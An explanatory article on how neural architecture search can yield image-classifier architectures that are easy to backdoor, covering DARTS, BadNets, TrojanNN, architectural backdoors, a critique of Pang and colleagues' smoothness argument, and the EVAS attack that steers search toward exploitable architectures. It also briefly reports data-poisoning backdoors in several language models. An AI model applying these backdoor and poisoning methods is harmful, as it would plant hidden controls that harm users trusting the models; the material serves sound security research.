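# How neural architecture search can produce architectures that are easy to backdoor

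## Background: architecture search and backdoors

Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically chooses the layers of a neural network and the connections between them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a model give an output of an attacker's choosing when the input contains a particular change, called the trigger. The model works normally on ordinary inputs. Researchers began to study NAS and backdoors together in 2021, out of concern that a network's layout affects how easily an attacker can control it, and that people who lack the computing power for a search may use someone else's layout. The founding experiments, from 2021 to 2023, used small image classifiers.

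### Architecture and weights

A neural network turns an input such as an image into an output such as a class label by passing numbers through a series of layers. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs and how they are connected. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the operations. For instance, a 3-by-3 convolution slides a small grid of numbers across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The use of a convolution at that point in the network is part of the architecture, and the numbers in the grid are weights.

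Training changes only the weights. It starts them at random values and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Someone who throws the weights away and trains again still has the same architecture.

For most of the field's history, people designed architectures by hand, much of it by trial and error. NAS automates this work. It is one part of AutoML, software that automates the steps from raw data to a deployable model. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) notes that Microsoft, Google and IBM have all released AutoML products. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces NAS back to the late 1980s, but NAS drew wide attention only in 2017, when Zoph and Le published a search that used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four weeks.

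### Search space, search strategy, performance estimate

Researchers usually describe a NAS method by its search space, search strategy and way of estimating performance, a division that comes from *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018).

The search space is the set of architectures that a search can return. Early methods searched over whole networks, which was slow. Most later methods search for a cell, a small block of operations, and repeat it to build the full network. Elsken and colleagues cite an estimated sevenfold speed-up from this change alone.

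A standard example is the space that Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NATS-Bench*, built for comparing search methods. Its cell has four nodes, numbered 0 to 3. Each node holds a feature map, which is a grid of values that the network has computed from the image so far. A connection runs from every node to every higher-numbered one, which makes six connections: 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3. Each connection carries one of five operations:

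- zeroize, which cuts the connection
- a skip connection, which passes the values on unchanged
- a 1-by-1 convolution
- a 3-by-3 convolution
- 3-by-3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood

A node adds up whatever arrives. Node 3, for example, holds

$$x^{(3)} = o^{(0,3)}(x^{(0)}) + o^{(1,3)}(x^{(1)}) + o^{(2,3)}(x^{(2)}),$$

where $o^{(i,j)}$ is the operation on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$. Five options on each of six connections give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ candidate cells. Many of these amount to the same computation, since a cut or a skip can make two different-looking cells equivalent. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, counts 6,466 distinct cells after merging the duplicates.

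The skeleton around the cell stays fixed. It begins with one convolution, continues with three stages of five identical cells each, and ends with a layer that produces the class scores. Changing one operation in the cell therefore changes it in fifteen places in the network. Dong and colleagues trained every candidate on three image datasets and published the results, so researchers can look up an accuracy instead of spending hours measuring it. CIFAR-10, the most important of these datasets for the later experiments, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

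The search strategy decides which candidates to try. Random sampling is the simplest and does better than one might expect. Evolutionary methods keep a population of architectures, alter a good one, for example by swapping one operation for another, and add the result to the population. In reinforcement learning, a controller network proposes architectures and is rewarded when they perform well. The standard gradient-based method is DARTS, described below.

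The search strategy uses a performance estimate to judge how good each candidate is. The most direct way to get this estimate is to train the candidate fully and measure its accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training. Over a whole search this can take thousands of GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor working for a day), so most methods take shortcuts, such as training for fewer rounds, using part of the data, or training a smaller copy of the network. Elsken and colleagues warn that the ranking of candidates can change dramatically when the shortcut estimate differs too much from the result of full training. Pang and colleagues add the security concern that estimates made early in training favour architectures that learn fast at the start.

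### DARTS

Gradient descent, the method that trains weights, needs quantities that it can change by small amounts. The choice between a convolution and a pooling operation is not of that kind. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got round this by putting all the operations on every connection at once and learning how much each should count. If $O$ is the set of operations, a connection computes the mixture

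$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x).$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores $\alpha$, one for each operation, into positive shares that add up to one. On a connection of the NATS-Bench cell, all five scores start at zero, so each operation has a share of 20%. If the score of the 3-by-3 convolution then rises to 2 and that of the skip connection to 1, the shares become about 56% for the convolution, 21% for the skip connection and just under 8% for each of the other three operations. Thirty such scores describe the whole cell, and gradient descent can adjust them all.

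The scores and the weights depend on each other, because a set of scores is only as good as the network one can train with it. Liu and colleagues therefore state the task as a problem on two levels:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha).$$

The inner problem finds the weights $w^*$ that minimise the training loss for given scores. The outer problem finds the scores that minimise the validation loss when the network uses $w^*$. Keeping the training and validation data separate matters. When Liu and colleagues alternated between tuning the scores and the weights on all the data combined, the resulting network misclassified 4.16% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.29% for a cell from random search.

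Solved exactly, the problem would require a full training run after every small change to the scores. DARTS replaces that run with a single training step:

$$\nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \approx \nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\, \alpha\big).$$

Here $w$ stands for the current weights and $\xi$ for the step size. The algorithm estimates how the validation loss would respond to a change in the scores if the weights had moved one step further. This involves a second derivative, which the method approximates by shifting the weights slightly in two opposite directions and comparing the gradients. Setting $\xi = 0$ removes the second derivative and makes the search faster, but the results are somewhat worse. The program alternates between one update of the scores on validation data and one update of the weights on training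 data. Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that this converges, but found that it does in practice with a suitable $\xi$. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes DARTS as alternating in this way.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the highest-scoring operation on each connection and removes the others. The original version also drops the zero operation at this point and keeps only the two strongest connections into each node of an image cell. Liu and colleagues searched with a network of 8 cells, then built a larger one of 20 cells, discarded the weights from the search and trained the new network from scratch, so the search contributed only an architecture to the final network. That network reached a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 after 4 GPU days of searching, while an earlier reinforcement-learning search had used 2,000 GPU days to reach 2.65%.

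The method can also fail badly. Dong and colleagues found that when DARTS searched the NATS-Bench space on CIFAR-10, it quickly settled on cells full of skip connections. The resulting networks averaged 60% to 65% test accuracy, depending on the version of DARTS, while random search averaged about 94%. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the approximate gradient, which shrink with more search data. White and colleagues cite several other studies in which gradient-based search favoured skip connections.

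### Supernets and training-free scores

The mixed network that DARTS trains is an example of a supernet, one large network with shared weights that contains every candidate architecture as a subnetwork. To judge a candidate, the search switches on its operations and uses their weights from the supernet. This saves a lot of computation because thirty operations (five on each of six connections) cover all 15,625 cells of the running example. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* that effective searches on CIFAR-10 took 0.1 GPU days, where early methods could take tens of thousands. They also identify the main weakness, which is that a well-trained supernet does not necessarily contain good subnetworks. Published evidence conflicts on whether supernets even rank candidates in the right order.

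Training-free scores, also known as zero-cost proxies, rate an architecture before any training. A typical score takes seconds to compute because it needs only one pass of a small batch of data through a network with random weights. Some scores use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network learns. The reliability of training-free scores is doubtful. White and colleagues report that counting a network's parameters is surprisingly competitive with the leading scores, and *InTrain* (2026) cites benchmark studies in which many scores correlate inconsistently with accuracy across datasets and search spaces. Combining scores does not always help. *ZAPS* (2026) reports that the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations correlate at 0.996 on the NATS-Bench cells, so the second adds almost nothing to the first.

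Some more recent searches use language models, which can write or modify architecture code directly, so the search isn't limited to a fixed list of operations. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model first develops a seed architecture. The system then divides this architecture into slots with several alternatives for each, and a conventional search method picks among them.

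### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the danger of outsourcing training. A supplier could deliver a network that performs excellently on the customer's own test data but misbehaves on inputs the supplier has chosen. The customer cannot easily notice this, because nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its millions of weights.

A common way to write down a trigger uses a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, define the triggered version of an input $x$ as

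$$x' = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was. A 3-by-3 sticker in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image would have a mask of 1 on 9 of the 1,024 pixels and 0 elsewhere. A backdoored model $f$ gives the correct label, $f(x) = y$, for the ordinary image and the attacker's target class, $f(x') = t$, for the triggered one, both with high probability. The mask and pattern can be the same for every image. They can also differ from image to image, in which case the trigger is input-aware and a small separate network, the trigger generator, computes it afresh for each input.

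Two percentages measure how well an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, because a user would reject a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs. The ASR should be compared with the rate for a model that ignores the trigger. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model of this kind still assigns about 10% of the images to the target class, unless the tester leaves out the images that belong there.

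*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes three places where an attacker can put a backdoor: the training data, the weights and the architecture. An attacker can add training images that carry the trigger and, usually, a false label, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. An attacker can also edit the weights directly or train them with a malicious goal. A backdoor in the architecture can be, for example, an extra branch that overrides the normal output when the trigger appears.

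The distinction matters when a user defends against backdoors by retraining from scratch, which means discarding all supplied weights and training again from random ones on their own data. This removes a backdoor in the weights. It also removes one that came from poisoned data, provided that the new training set contains no poisoned examples. But it doesn't change the architecture, so a backdoor there can remain.

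*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three backdoored versions of VGG-11, a hand-designed image network, on CIFAR-10. One had a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, as in BadNets, one had hand-edited weights, and one had a backdoor in its architecture. Each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The weights were then reset and the networks retrained on photographs of faces. The trigger now affected the first two versions no more than it affected a network that had never had a backdoor. In the third, it still cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing, while accuracy on images without the trigger fell only modestly.

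That backdoor was a mechanism that people had designed and built into the network, and an inspector could in principle find it. An architecture from the NATS-Bench space contains no such part, only ordinary convolutions, pooling and skip connections from a public list. It may still be backdoor-prone, that is, unusually easy to control with a trigger, whether its training data are clean or poisoned. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang and colleagues examined whether a search can produce such architectures by accident, simply through the way it looks for accuracy. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, they set out to build an attack in which someone steers the search towards such architectures on purpose, publishes only the architecture and leaves the victim to train it on clean data.

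## Why ordinary search favours architectures that are easier to attack

A search that looks only for accuracy can still produce networks that are easier to backdoor than hand-designed ones. Pang and colleagues found this in *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (USENIX Security 2022), though the difference they measured was small but consistent. They suggest that searches select networks that learn fast, because they evaluate candidates early in training, and that the properties that make a network learn fast also help an attacker. This explanation is plausible, but other research contradicts parts of it.

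### Ten search methods and seven hand-designed networks

The hand-designed group contained well-known image networks such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Nine of the ten search methods, including DARTS, choose an architecture by evolution, reinforcement learning or gradient descent. The tenth, Random, draws an architecture from the search space regardless of how well it performs. The search space resembles the original DARTS space and has ten operations, including a skip connection, two kinds of pooling and several sizes of convolution.

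Pang and colleagues trained every network the same way, for 600 passes over the data. They used three datasets of 32-by-32 colour images: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes; and ImageNet32, which has 60 classes from ImageNet, shrunk to that size. On CIFAR-10 all the networks were about equally accurate, between 95.1% and 97.2%, so poor training in one group can't explain a difference under attack there. On ImageNet32 the nine searched architectures were more accurate, at 73.0% to 76.8% against 62.3% to 73.9% for the hand-designed group.

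### The backdoor test

BadNets uses a fixed trigger, but the attack in this test, TrojanNN, computes a trigger to suit the network. It starts from a network that has already learned from clean data. The attacker picks a few target neurons, which are single outputs of an inner layer, and adjusts the trigger's pixels until those neurons respond strongly. The attacker then trains the network further on ordinary images with correct labels and triggered images with the target label. Pang and colleagues write the aim of such an attack as

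$$\min_{r,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, \ell(f_\theta(x + r), t)\big],$$

where $r$ is the trigger, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $t$ is the target class and $\ell$ is the error on a single image. The term with $y$ keeps the network accurate on ordinary images, the term with $t$ makes it obey the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the default setting of Pang and colleagues, the trigger was a partly transparent patch of 3 by 3 pixels and the attack used two target neurons in the last layer but one.

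On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate close to 100% on most of the searched networks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points. On the DARTS architecture, it had a success rate of 99.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. The attack also tended to work better on the searched networks on the other two datasets.

The gap is modest, however. On CIFAR-10, backdoor attacks on the searched networks succeeded about two percentage points more often and reduced ordinary accuracy by about one point less. The hand-designed networks were also vulnerable, with plotted success rates above 90% on all three datasets.

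The number of target neurons changes the size of the gap. Pang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with one, two, four and eight target neurons. In every setting, the attack succeeded more often on the searched networks and reduced their accuracy less. Between one and four neurons, the difference in success rate shrank, while the difference in lost accuracy tended to grow. They interpret this to mean that a trigger aimed at more neurons is stronger but interferes more with how the network processes ordinary images. The searched networks showed less of this trade-off, which suggests that they can fit clean and triggered images at the same time. The choice of architecture therefore affects the success rate most when the trigger targets few neurons.

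TrojanNN changes a network's weights, so the test measures how readily the network takes on a backdoor. Retraining from scratch on clean data would remove this backdoor. An architecture that stays easy to trigger after clean retraining is a different and more worrying problem, and finding one took a search designed for that purpose, which the next section describes.

### The other attacks

Pang and colleagues ran four other kinds of attack, and the searched networks generally did worse in those too.

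The most important attack for what follows uses adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change, computed for that image, that makes an ordinary network misclassify it without any poisoning. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in repeated small steps, using the network's gradient to choose the direction. On CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded against the searched networks more than 90% of the time when the target was the second most likely class, and more than 75% of the time when it was the least likely one. The searched networks also shared weak points. In a test with 1,000 images, more than 300 led to successful attacks on seven searched networks, while fewer than ten did so on seven hand-designed ones.

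With 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels randomly scrambled, the searched networks also lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. An attacker who could only send queries to a network built a closer copy of a searched network than of a hand-designed one. It was also easier to tell whether a given image had been in a searched network's training data.

### Why the random architecture matters

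Searched and hand-designed networks use different operations, have different sizes and repeat different kinds of blocks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of searching. Random networks from the same search space are a better baseline for isolating that effect, at least roughly, because they use the same operations as searched networks but were not selected for performance.

In the backdoor test, most of the searched networks gave similar results, but Random did not. Pang and colleagues infer that the vulnerability is specific to the architectures that searches pick, rather than shared by everything in the search space. This inference is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. They report Random's result only as a position in a plot, and they left Random out of the test that varied the number of target neurons.

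*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) provides some independent support, though for adversarial examples, not backdoors. They drew cells at random from the DARTS space four times, built networks from them and attacked the networks with PGD on CIFAR-10. The random networks still classified 14.5% of the attacked images correctly on average, against 7.1% for the DARTS cell and 9.3% and 9.8% for the cells from two of its successors. They conclude that the search methods are at fault, not the space. The random results had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so an unlucky draw can be about as fragile as a searched cell. The random networks were also less accurate on ordinary images, at 95.6% against about 97%.

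### From early judging to fast learning

The proposed cause begins with the shortcuts that let a search judge candidates before they finish training. DARTS is an extreme case because it uses a single training step. Suppose one architecture would end at 97% accuracy but learns slowly at first, while another would end at 96.5% but gets close to that in the first few rounds. A search that compares them early favours the second. Pang and colleagues call this ability to learn quickly trainability and connect it with a smooth loss surface and low gradient variance.

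The loss surface is the loss as a function of the weights. It is smooth if the gradient changes little when the weights change little, or formally if there is a small constant $K$ such that

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le K \,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for all weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$. On a smooth surface the gradient at one point remains a good guide some distance away, so training can take confident steps. Measuring $K$ directly is difficult. Pang and colleagues instead moved trained networks away from their final weights in two random directions and plotted how the loss changed. The plots for the DARTS architecture and for ENAS, another searched one, were flatter than those for ResNet and DenseNet. They saw the same when they changed the input image and left the weights alone.

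Gradient variance concerns noise. Training computes each gradient $g$ from a small batch of images, and different batches give different answers. The variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2\big]$$

measures how far a single answer typically lies from the average. If it is low, every batch points in nearly the same direction and the network makes quick progress. Before training, the variance of the searched networks was more than two orders of magnitude below that of the hand-designed ones. It then grew during training, while that of the hand-designed networks stayed about the same.

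### How fast learning could help an attacker

TrojanNN uses gradients to solve two optimisation problems, one for the trigger and one for the weights. Low variance makes these gradients easier to estimate, and smoothness makes them more useful to the attacker.

For the weights, Pang and colleagues rely on a known bound for training with noisy gradients, which they apply to poisoned training data. With a constant step size $\eta$ and $T$ steps it becomes

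$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big] \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{T\eta\,(2 - K\eta)} + \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2 - K\eta}.$$

The left side is the expected gap between the loss that training reaches and the best loss. $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the gradient variance. More steps shrink the first fraction but not the second. Reducing $\sigma^2$ by a factor of 100 shrinks the second fraction by the same factor, and a smaller $K$ shrinks both. A network with low gradient variance and a small $K$ should therefore fit its training data more closely, including any poisoned examples.

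This argument has several weaknesses. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and a network with a smaller upper limit does not necessarily end with a lower loss. A bound of this form also requires a convex loss, one with a single valley, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Training can therefore settle in the wrong valley and stay there however many steps it takes. Finally, the difference of two orders of magnitude exists before training, but TrojanNN attacks a network after training, when the difference has narrowed.

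The step from weights to inputs is weaker still. Pang and colleagues state a theorem that a network whose loss is smooth in the weights, with constant $K$, is even smoother in the input, with constant $K/\sqrt{n}$ for an input of $n$ numbers. The proof in their 2021 preprint contains an error. They assume that the squares of the weights in each row of the first layer's matrix add up to 1, then claim that the absolute values add up to at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under that assumption, the absolute values add up to at least 1. For the row (0.71, −0.71), they add up to 1.41, but the claimed maximum is 0.71. A corrected proof gives a constant of $K\|A\|^2$, where $\|A\|$ is the size of the first layer's matrix, and this can be larger than $K$. The claim that searched networks are smoother in the input therefore depends on the plots.

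There is hardly any analysis of backdoors themselves. Pang and colleagues argue that a backdoor attack combines the methods of adversarial examples and data poisoning, so a network that is weak against both will be weak against backdoors, but they omit the details for lack of space. In their own experiments, deeper versions of the DARTS cell were harder to backdoor but lost more accuracy when the training labels were wrong, which doesn't fit this argument well.

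The variance measurements also omit Random, the most obvious check on whether fast learning causes the vulnerability. If it does, Random should have a higher gradient variance than the searched architectures, since Random was the exception under attack.

### Shallow, wide cells and skip connections

The preference for fast learners should be visible in the cells that searches choose. Pang and colleagues looked at three features of cells, including depth and width. Depth is the number of connections on the longest path from a cell's inputs to its output. Width is the combined width of the inner nodes that connect directly to the inputs. A cell with four inner nodes side by side has depth 2 and width $4c$, where $c$ is the width of one node, while a cell with the four nodes in a chain has depth 5.

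| Search method | Skip connections | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAS | 4 | 2 | 4c |
| DARTS | 3 | 3 | 3c |
| AmoebaNet | 2 | 4 | 3c |
| ENAS | 2 | 2 | 5c |
| PDARTS | 2 | 4 | 2c |
| DrNAS | 1 | 4 | 2c |
| NASNet | 1 | 2 | 5c |
| PC-DARTS | 1 | 2 | 4c |
| SGAS | 1 | 3 | 2c |

Pang and colleagues report an average depth of 2.8 and an average width of $3.3c$, although the nine depths in the table average 2.9. They cite earlier research that found wide, shallow cells easier to train than narrow, deep ones with the same number of nodes and connections.

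Skip connections make training easier by helping gradients reach earlier layers. A block with a skip connection computes $F(x) + x$, whose derivative is $F'(x) + 1$. Because of the 1, the gradient reaches earlier layers even if the layers inside $F$ pass on almost none of it. This is one reason searches like DARTS tend to favour skip connections. They also help an attacker who needs the gradient at the input.

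The table only partly supports the argument. It includes neither Random nor any hand-designed network, so it cannot show that searched cells are unusual. The number of skip connections can be roughly compared with chance, however. A DARTS cell has eight connections, so choosing uniformly at random among the nine operations other than zero would produce about 0.9 skip connections per cell. The nine searched cells average 1.9, about twice that, though four of them have only one.

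The cells also differ a good deal from each other. DrNAS has a deep, narrow cell with one skip connection, while ENAS has a shallow, wide one with two. If these features controlled the risk, DrNAS should have been clearly harder to backdoor, yet most of the searched networks gave similar results. A difference might not show, though, when attack success rates are close to 100%. The best evidence that the features matter is that DARTS cells altered to have more depth and no skip connections had a lower attack success rate, as the section on hardening describes.

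### Do searched networks really have smoother losses?

The comparison of searched and hand-designed networks by Devaguptapu and colleagues can be used to test the smoothness claim, because it includes two attacks that differ only in how they use the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, while PGD takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Both could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The table gives the accuracy of some of the networks on CIFAR-10.

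| Network | Ordinary images | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (hand-designed) | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| DenseNet-169 (hand-designed) | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| VGG-16 (hand-designed) | 94.1% | 52.4% | 20.0% |
| DARTS (searched) | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% |
| NSGA-Net (searched) | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| ProxylessNAS (searched) | 97.9% | 51.7% | 3.2% |

Tests with PGD confirm the finding of Pang and colleagues that searched networks are easier to attack. Tests with FGSM mostly do not, which counts against their explanation. If the loss were very smooth in the input, the gradient would hardly change as the input moved, and one large step (FGSM) would do nearly as much harm as many small ones (PGD). The difference between the two attacks is 51 percentage points for the DARTS network and 28 for ResNet-18, as one would expect if the searched network's loss were more curved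 around its inputs.

These networks were not all trained the same way, because Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights where they could and otherwise trained a network until it reached its published accuracy. Size may also affect robustness. In four of the five network families they examined on ImageNet, larger versions were more robust, and in the fifth this held up to about 20 million parameters. The DARTS network for CIFAR-10 has only 3.4 million parameters.

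On ImageNet, the advantage of hand-designed networks is mostly limited to DenseNet. Counting an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five, DenseNet kept 6.9% or 10.5% accuracy under PGD, depending on its size. VGG-16 kept 1.6% and ResNet-18 kept 2.4%, while the searched networks DARTS and ProxylessNAS kept 2.9% and 6.5%. EfficientNet, a family that starts from a searched network and enlarges it systematically, did best, with 17.0% for its best member.

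A larger body of work treats smoothness as a protection. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes AdvRush, a 2021 search method that favours architectures with a smoother loss around the input and so obtains more robust networks. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested the same idea on all 6,466 distinct cells of NAS-Bench-201. They estimated how sharply each network's loss curves around an input and compared this with its accuracy under attack. Networks with low curvature tended to be more robust to small changes to the image, but this relationship no longer held for larger changes.

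The two views can be reconciled to some extent. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the error for the target class, and the gradient at the current image has length $\|g\|$. On a surface with smoothness constant $K$, a well-chosen step is certain to lower the error by at least

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2K}.$$

A small $K$ helps the attacker if the gradient stays the same, but a flat surface usually has small gradients too, so the numerator and denominator fall together. Pang and colleagues consider only the reliability of the attacker's steps, whereas the defenders consider how far each step gets. Whether a smoother network is easier to attack depends on which effect is larger, and plots of the loss along two random directions cannot show which one is.

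### What a complete search space shows

Jung and colleagues tested every cell in the search space, so their data can separate the effect of a network's layout from the effect of its size. They compared the 408 cells with exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. Among these cells, average accuracy across several kinds of adversarial attack ranged from 21% to 40%, so changing the layout alone can nearly double accuracy under attack.

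In most of the twenty best cells, the two convolutions are stacked one after the other, and none has a convolution that leads straight from the cell's input to its output. This fits the idea that shallow cells are riskier. Skip connections looked less harmful than Pang and colleagues would predict, since a skip from input to output did not seem to hurt as long as the cell also contained stacked convolutions. The survey *AutoML* (2019) reports a related finding by Guo and colleagues that densely connected architectures tend to be more robust. DenseNet, the best hand-designed network in much of the comparison above, consists largely of dense connections.

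Jung and colleagues also ran a local search on the space for accuracy on clean images, and it found cells that kept 41.2% accuracy under a weak PGD attack. When they searched for accuracy under FGSM instead, accuracy under PGD rose to 48.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.9%. The most robust cell in the space would have kept 58.9% under PGD. These searches used the results of fully trained networks, so aiming for clean accuracy was enough to lead the search away from the most robust cells. Judging candidates before training finished may make this worse.

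All these results concern adversarial examples. They are relevant to backdoors only to the extent that the two kinds of attack share a cause, which Pang and colleagues assumed but did not work out.

### Skip connections under a backdoor attack

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, tested how skip connections affect backdoors. They took ResNet-18, poisoned 5% of its CIFAR-10 training images and weakened its skip connections by multiplying their signal by a factor between 0 and 1. Weakening them during training made almost no difference to the attack success rate. The network learned the backdoor through its other parts. This fits the long-known fact that backdoors also work on VGG, a network without skip connections.

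Weakening the skip connections in certain layers after training reduced the attack success rate much faster than clean accuracy. Removing the skip connection in the most sensitive layer cut the success rate of BadNets from 97.0% to zero, but clean accuracy also fell from 92.0% to 14.3%. Brief further training on clean images brought accuracy back to 89.1% and left the success rate at 0.3%. With the skip connection in place, the same extra training left the success rate at 96.7%. A trained ResNet therefore does send the trigger's signal through its skip connections, but it doesn't need them to learn the trigger. This makes it hard to treat the number of skip connections as a direct measure of risk.

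In *BadRes*, He, Chen and colleagues (2022) call residual connections, another name for skip connections, a fundamental weakness, but their experiment does not support so broad a claim. They replaced the usual $F(x) + x$ in one layer of a vision transformer with $F(x) - 0.5x$ and poisoned 10% of the training data. The backdoor then succeeded on every triggered ImageNet picture, while BadNets on the unaltered network succeeded on 84.3%. On CIFAR-100 the rates were almost the same, at 96.0% for the altered network and 95.6% for BadNets. The experiment shows what an attacker can do with an altered connection, but it does not show whether ordinary ones add any risk.

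*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) fits better with the idea that fast learning matters. Its defence uses a network with a shortcut branch, on the assumption that this branch tends to learn poisoned examples early in training. Even when an attacker optimised the trigger to keep it out of the branch, the defence cut the attack's success rate on the original branch from 99.8% to 0.01%. Triggers are evidently easy to learn, and a fast route through a network can learn them first. But the designers built this branch for that purpose, and a searched cell with many skip connections need not behave the same way.

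### The same poisoned data on different architectures

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply one backdoor attack to a range of networks, and some find almost no difference between them. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), BadNets had a success rate between 99.6% and 100% on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121. *SPA* (2025) reports more than 98% for its own attack on five networks from the ResNet, VGG and MobileNet families. When an attack almost always succeeds, there is no room for a measurable difference between architectures. Similarly, the gap that Pang and colleagues measured was widest when the attack targeted only one neuron.

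Studies that do find differences between architectures disagree about which are easier to backdoor. Two of them concern federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates computed from their own data. With 10% of the data poisoned, *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) finds that ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have many parallel paths, are clearly easier to backdoor than VGG-16 and a vision transformer. This would fit the suspicion about skip connections. But the attack in *DOPA* (2025) worked better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-18, with an average success rate of 99% across twelve defences. *DOPA* suggests that VGG-16 has enough spare parameters to learn the trigger without affecting anything else.

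The choice of trigger may explain much of the conflict. The study that favours parallel paths uses its own fractal trigger, which works best on networks with parallel paths. *IU* (2026) has a similar problem. With the same share of data poisoned for each network, its attack succeeded less often on a vision transformer (75.4% with 0.62% of the data poisoned) than on convolutional networks. But a convolutional network had generated the trigger, so the trigger may simply have been a poor match for the transformer.

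In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a data-poisoning backdoor succeeded 95.2% of the time on GPT-2, 89.5% on LLaMA2-7B, 89.1% on Mistral-7B and 85.7% on TinyLlama. The paper attributes these differences to architecture, but the models also differ in size and training data, either of which could explain a gap of nearly ten points.

None of these comparisons includes a searched architecture, so they can't confirm or refute the backdoor result of Pang and colleagues. A proper test would take many architectures from one search space, including randomly drawn ones, train them all the same way, and attack them all with a trigger weak enough to fail on some.

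## How an attacker can steer the search: the EVAS method

An ordinary search finds easily attacked architectures only by accident. *The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2023) introduces a method for finding them on purpose, called EVAS, short for "exploitable and vulnerable arch search". Pang and colleagues first posted the paper in 2022 as *Neural Architectural Backdoors*.

EVAS scores each candidate architecture by estimating how easily a separate network could learn to make triggers for it. It then evolves a population of candidates towards the most vulnerable architectures, without training any of them. The evidence for the score comes from one small search space, and research on similar scores suggests that it might work less well in others.

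### What the attacker controls

The attacker publishes only an architecture. The victim adopts it because it classifies well and running a new search would take a lot of computing power. The victim then trains it from random weights on clean data and may inspect the trained model for backdoors before using it. The attacker never touches the weights, the training data or the training process, whereas BadNets and TrojanNN must change at least one of them.

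To exploit the architecture, the attacker also needs a trigger generator, the small network that computes a trigger for each image. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trains a model with the chosen architecture, then trains a generator to control that model, using the same dataset as the victim. The victim uses the attacker's model as it is, trains it further on clean data, or keeps only the architecture and retrains from scratch.

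Only retraining from scratch matches the threat model, because in the other two cases the victim accepts weights from the attacker. It is also the hardest case for the attacker, since the generator has to work on a network with weights it was not trained on.

### Why the trigger differs from image to image

BadNets puts the same pattern on every image, which makes the pattern easy to find. A defence called Neural Cleanse computes, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the model assign all images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) evades this defence by giving each image its own trigger, so there is no single small pattern to find. Pang and colleagues adopted the idea.

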